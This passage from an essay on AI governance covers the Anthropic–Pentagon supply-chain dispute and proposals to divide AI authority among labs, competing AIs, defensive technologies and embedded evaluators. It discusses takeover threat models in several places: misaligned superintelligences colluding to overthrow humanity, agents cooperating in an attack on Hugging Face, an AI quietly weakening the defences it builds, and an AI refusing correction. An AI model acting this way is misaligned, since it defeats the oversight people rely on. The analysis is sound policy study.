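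Lin found that the government set out to make an example of a critic. The government based its whole case on a four-page memo, and later conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic couldn't see, change or switch off a model once the military had it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing that "we are very close here". Lin agreed that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but did not accept that it could punish a supplier for disagreeing.

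The Washington majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

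The majority's fear has some basis, because the developer of a model decides what it will refuse, and a customer can't easily find every refusal by testing. But a definition that ignores motive could cover almost any supplier that sets terms. Anthropic makes this argument in its request for a rehearing, filed on 13 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

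The government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile both rulings stand, so the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 20 November Michael repeated on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, and asked who was in the department's supply chain if not weapons developers (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

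Each side says it is protecting the public from someone who isn't accountable to the public, and each has a point. Voters chose neither Amodei nor "all lawful uses", and Congress has not settled whether AI may combine the data that agencies can legally buy. A law would settle this better than a company's contract or a secretary's ultimatum, and it would bind every supplier.

The dispute also tests the idea that AI developers could stand in for the soldiers who refuse. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). One company's refusal therefore delayed the government by some months and caused it some trouble, but the disruption would have been greater if every developer had insisted on the same limits. OpenAI says its own contracts with the department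 rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast. If those limits have real force, it is hard to see why the department wouldn't accept Anthropic's. Amodei told his staff in February that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but he was describing a competitor.

### Which replies hold up

Defenders of state control can answer that companies and AIs are less accountable than governments. Voters can remove a president, but they can't remove the head of an AI company, and nobody could remove a guardian AI that refused correction. This reply is correct, and it rebuts the case for leaving superhuman AI to its developers out of distrust of governments, but it doesn't show that governments are safe. A company with no accountability and no army may be less dangerous than a state that is usually accountable to its voters. The reply also becomes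 weaker as AI makes companies more powerful, or as governments hold fewer real elections.

States can also write controls into a treaty, as the MIRI draft does with its mutual inspections and vetoes. These would help against a government that tried to build forbidden AI, but they would do little to protect that government's own citizens. The United States and China could each obey every article and still use permitted AI to watch their own people, and neither would have much reason to complain about the other. Protection at home has to come from courts, legislatures and elections. Lin's ruling provided some, but it came six months after the event and a higher court could overturn it.

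The best reply is that a halt concentrates less power than a race does. If a race ends with one government or company holding superhuman AI, its leaders could do without workers, soldiers and allies. Under a halt, nobody has such an AI, so rulers still need people who can refuse to cooperate. This is a good answer to worries about both gradual disempowerment and coups, as long as the halt also applies to the governments that enforce it. A state that builds superhuman AI while forbidding it to everyone else would still pose the same danger, and it would have no competitors.

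Even a genuine halt would not fully solve this problem. Today's AI is good enough for the surveillance Amodei described, and officials could use powers to inspect computers and track researchers for other purposes. Bengio warns that licensing can create a similar problem in the private sector by leaving the most powerful systems to the few laboratories that get a licence. If a halt lasted for decades, officials would have that long to misuse their inspection and tracking powers. People could take those powers back only if the authority remained weaker than the public and the other states around it.

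## Dividing authority among many holders

Dividing an authority among many holders is one way to keep it weaker than the public and its neighbours. Several schemes for stopping dangerous AI divide the power to do so among laboratories, AIs, regulators or ordinary people with better defences.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

The most detailed scheme is Bengio's "Plan B", the network of laboratories in several democracies that would build defensive AIs. The laboratories would be independent non-profits with no other purpose. Governments would provide most of the funding and negotiate it jointly, so that none could attach conditions to suit its own army or economy. The rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI to seek military or economic dominance. A multilateral umbrella organization would set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power. It would also coordinate with a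 body representing all countries, including non-democracies, and share some safety methods with them.

Bengio doesn't want companies to do this work because their investors expect growing revenue. An AI that can't act by itself is safer but has fewer commercial uses, and a company that made an important discovery would probably keep it to itself. The laboratories he proposes would share their progress with each other but hide much of it from everyone else, because a rogue AI could read published defences and design its attacks around them. Whoever built the rogue AI would also probably have started from the latest published research.

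The plan in Bengio's *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* depends on avoiding a single point of failure. If one laboratory produced a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose, that AI would face several good AIs that were at least as capable. If one member country stopped being a democracy, the others would have comparable AI.

But having more laboratories also creates more chances of producing a rogue AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory's AI has a 10% chance of going rogue, and that a rogue always wins if no equally capable AI opposes it. A single laboratory then carries a 10% risk of disaster. With five independent laboratories, the chance of at least one rogue is 41%, but the chance that rogues outnumber good AIs is under 1%. The network is safer than the single laboratory only if the good AIs win more than about 77% of the time when they outnumber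 the rogues. That win rate would be hard to achieve if attack is much easier than defence.

When laboratories share their progress, they also pass on their mistakes, so a flaw in a common method could turn all five AIs rogue at once. Bengio wants the laboratories to pursue different approaches, which would help. But each laboratory has to adopt the others' best methods to stay equal in strength, and this makes their approaches more alike.

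### The least secure laboratory

In a 1983 paper, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two ways a group can depend on its members. On an island where each resident builds one stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. When several batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the best shot matters. If Bengio's network were looking for a defence, one laboratory's success would help all of them, as with the batteries. But the network's secrecy would depend on its least secure laboratory, as the island depends on the lowest stretch of wall.

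If ten laboratories each had a 3% chance per year of a serious leak, the chance of at least one would be 26% a year and 78% over five years. Since the laboratories share their work, each leak could give outsiders the discoveries of all ten. The umbrella organization could reduce the damage by having laboratories exchange test results and defensive tools but keep their model weights private, though this would make the AIs less equal.

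Secrecy also makes the ban on seeking dominance hard to trust. The Chinese government would see a group of democracies working closely with their national-security agencies to secretly build the most capable AIs they could. It might reasonably doubt that those agencies would respect the ban in a crisis. Foreign inspectors could reassure it, but they might also leak the work.

### AIs that watch each other

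Turchin and colleagues also describe a version of their net of AIs without the secrecy. In this "open net", many teams freely exchange ideas, data and results. No team gets far ahead, teams outside the net fall behind, and several teams reach superhuman AI at about the same time, so their AIs can restrain each other. A team that stopped publishing would reveal that it was working in secret. But such silence can also start a race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission and urged Stalin to build a bomb.

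Openness has not lasted well under competition. OpenAI began in 2015 with a promise to spread AI as widely as it safely could. In 2023 it declined to publish the size or training method of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. Turchin and colleagues also cite work by Bostrom and others that found lower overall risk with fewer teams, and lower still if teams don't know each other's capabilities. That finding counts against a net of AIs, which needs many teams that know each other's capabilities well.

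The AIs also have to stay roughly equal after they appear. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, pointed out that this depends on how their capabilities grow. If they all grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth speeds up as an AI becomes more capable, a small lead widens. Suppose one AI starts 10% ahead of another, and each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability. When the second AI has doubled in capability, the first is 22% ahead. When the second has grown tenfold, the first is 11 times as capable as the second. Sharing discoveries would slow the widening of the gap, but only if it happened faster than the leader was improving.

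The writer David Brin proposes having AIs compete to catch each other's misconduct. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) says that almost everyone imagines AI as a corporate slave, an ever-expanding blob or a single all-powerful machine, and that all three lead to disaster. In his WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that only rivalry between powerful people has ever kept them in check, as when lawyers oppose each other in court.

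Brin would give each advanced AI a registered identity tied to a "soul kernel", a file in a specific piece of hardware. Anyone could contact that machine to check which AI they were dealing with, and people, companies and other AIs would refuse to do business with an AI that had no kernel. AIs that exposed others' misconduct would earn memory or processing power. He thinks this system could keep working long after AIs become too clever for human regulators to follow.

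The rewards would undermine the equality Brin wants. If each exposure earned an AI 5% more capacity, one that made 20 more exposures than its rival would end up with 2.7 times as much. An AI rewarded for accusations also has a motive to invent them, so somebody has to judge the evidence. Brin declines to say what courts for AIs would look like. If people can't follow what the AIs are doing, they can't judge the cases, and if an AI judges the cases, it becomes a central authority. Also, a rogue AI that steals what it needs doesn't depend on anyone's trust.

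Websites already use a version of Brin's identity checks. A browser trusts a site if one of many approved companies has issued it a certificate. In 2011 a hacker broke into one of these companies, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, and issued a false certificate for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Any approved company could issue a certificate for any site, so Google's users depended on the security of a firm most of them had never heard of. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar and later began requiring companies to record certificates in public logs that anyone could search. The logs let many parties watch each other, but they became universal because a few browser makers could impose them on everyone else.

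### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin would divide protection among the people who need it. He calls his approach defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies faster than threatening ones. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) lists examples, including sturdier infrastructure and better vaccines.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) tests the idea of dividing authority against *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario, superhuman AI arrives by 2027, and everyone's future depends on whether the leading AI is benevolent. In the bad ending, that AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases that spread unnoticed. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve.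 Because the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, he thinks the second-best AI could surely install filters and sensors in buildings by 2030.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Combined, these would cut spread 18-fold, though he gives a range of 10 to 20. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would roughly stop measles, but a tenfold cut wouldn't. If half of infections happen in places without the cleaner air, it cuts overall spread only 1.6-fold, and the combined cut falls to about sevenfold. Still, his argument doesn't require complete protection, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

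This works only if the leading AI doesn't control local police and health services, can't hack every country's defences at once, and can't persuade people that they don't need defending. To help people resist persuasion, Buterin would give them their own loyal AIs, slightly less intelligent than the leading AI. He thinks it might be enough at first for politicians, officials and key programmers to have them.

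Vitalik Buterin argues against building one dominant AI and trusting it to stay good, because people would have no countermeasures if it went wrong. He would rather strengthen everyone's defences ("armor the sheep") than rely on hunting down attackers. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that relying on one dominant AI is a mistake, but says people can't always choose between these methods. Societies deal with murder by hunting murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour. Kokotajlo thinks the most powerful AIs have to be aligned even if weaker ones aren't.

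Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the alignment tax to set a careful company back by more than that. Tom Davidson replied that physical defences take years to install, so a six-month lag should matter little. His argument is good if an AI needs factories and robots to take over, but weaker if it needs only a virus, because the attacker can release the virus in a day while the defenders still need years to install filters.

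In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. Few people pay for protection against something that hasn't happened, and better technology won't solve that problem.

### Whether the AIs would side with each other

The proposals by Bengio, Turchin, Brin and Buterin all depend on some of the AIs being aligned. One participant in the discussion of Buterin's essay pointed out that even thousands of AI companies would train their models with similar methods and data, so adding companies might only add misaligned AIs.

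Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they won. Another participant suggested that one of them might do better by siding with humans. Suppose three AIs each expect to get a third of the future, and humans offer one of them 80% to change sides. That AI would gain by accepting if its alliance with humans had more than about a 42% chance of winning. But people couldn't enforce such a deal against a superintelligence, or check that it meant to keep its word. The AIs might not trust each other either, unless they could read each other's code.

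The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face cooperated within hours, without any such bargain. Their cooperation makes it risky to assume that AIs will act as rivals just because they have separate names and owners, though it doesn't show that superintelligences would also cooperate.

An AI could also weaken the defences it was supposed to build. Davidson suggested asking human experts and the AI separately for their best defensive ideas, and treating it as a warning if the AI missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the warning meant. The AI could spend money on impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop it, and honest experts also disagree about which projects matter most.

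### Many regulators

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied how people manage shared resources without a central ruler or private ownership. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The villagers made the rule, and neighbours could check compliance by counting cows.

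Ostrom called a system polycentric if it had many formally independent centres of decision. In the 1970s she and her colleagues studied American police and found that small departments served neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, though larger organizations were better suited to running crime laboratories. Polycentric control of AI would give different jobs to different bodies. Chipmakers could refuse to supply a reckless developer, data centres could refuse to rent to it, insurers could raise its premiums, and states and national governments could each make rules. Several regulators could share an expensive testing laboratory. If one body made a mistake or fell under the industry's influence, the others might still act.

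Some of Ostrom's conditions for success fit AI well. The group of leading developers is small and easy to identify, and its members watch each other closely. But she found that lasting systems usually punish a first offence lightly and later ones more heavily. That works when a farmer grazes an extra cow, because the pasture recovers, but a developer's first offence could be creating a rogue superintelligence, and the harm might be permanent.

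The cases in her book were also mostly small, with at most about 15,000 people using a resource inside one country. When she applied her ideas to climate change in 2009, she warned of free riding and of activity moving to places with weaker rules. Unlike an alpine pasture, a training run can be moved to another country, so a polycentric system might be only as strict as the most permissive country with enough chips to host one.

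### What companies have accepted

AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and may benefit from such work, but the incident supports its argument.

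A team from METR began working at Anthropic in October with access much like an employee's, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at the company, can use most of its internal tools, and can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. It also reports that Anthropic can remove material in a few categories agreed in advance, and that METR can say publicly if it thinks the company removed too much.

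The evaluators can't see customers' data or privileged legal discussions, and Anthropic generally withholds the architecture of its models because the evaluators may also work for competitors. Bengio's laboratories would also have to balance sharing enough information against keeping secrets.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The two companies now rely partly on METR, a small organization, so a form of deception that METR misses at one company could get past it at the other too.

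Money and fear can also limit what evaluators learn. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators wrote publicly that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe the two will probably tell evaluators less.

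Evaluators still can't make a company stop, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that their work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, and even that doesn't always get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors.

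The White House accord of September 2026 calls for companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Most of the largest American technology companies supported the idea, so the accord may spread the practice further than two companies' promises would. But the accord is voluntary, so companies can legally ignore it.

California and Illinois have laws on AI auditors. A law can bind a developer that did not volunteer and punish one that refuses. But a state has no power over a federal military project or a laboratory in Beijing, and the Trump administration has set out to challenge state AI laws in court. An audit alone also stops nothing, so a law's effect depends heavily on what it requires after a bad result.

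### Whether a central rule is still needed

Most of the people behind these schemes also want central rules. Bengio's laboratories are a backup in case regulation fails, and in slides from 2025 he called for international treaties, along with hardware and software to verify them. Buterin opposed slowing AI down in 2024, but in January 2025, according to Bitcoinist, he wrote that people "also have to slow down the bad" through powerful regulations. By July he favoured a treaty on the most advanced hardware, with no exemption for armies. Kokotajlo also wants international coordination, though he compares it to the UN Security Council rather than a world ruler.

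Brin is the exception in doubting that a moratorium would slow AI at all, because only the "good guys" would obey it. A defender of his view could add that a global rule needs an enforcer with global power, which is the danger these schemes are meant to avoid. Officials may also set the limit on training at the wrong level. Air filters and secure software protect people even if others break the rules, and a dictator couldn't use air filters to harm people.

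Those who want a rule can answer that a single training run could upset the balance all these schemes depend on. Good AIs can restrain a rogue AI only if it isn't far ahead of them and most of them really are good. Limiting the largest training runs prevents sudden leads and gives people time to make sure that most AIs are good. A network of AIs can't reliably do these things itself, because its members gain by getting ahead and may all have the same flaw. This argument is the stronger one, provided that people can confine the rule to something narrow and easy to check, such as large clusters of chips.

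A central rule can also have several enforcers. In January 2025 Buterin suggested building a lock into industrial AI chips that would stop them from running unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover all these chips worldwide, so the signers couldn't switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running, as the issuers of Aguirre's chip licences could. But as with the shared licences that Scher and colleagues suggest, any one signer could stop every chip by refusing to sign, which would give it a lot of bargaining power.
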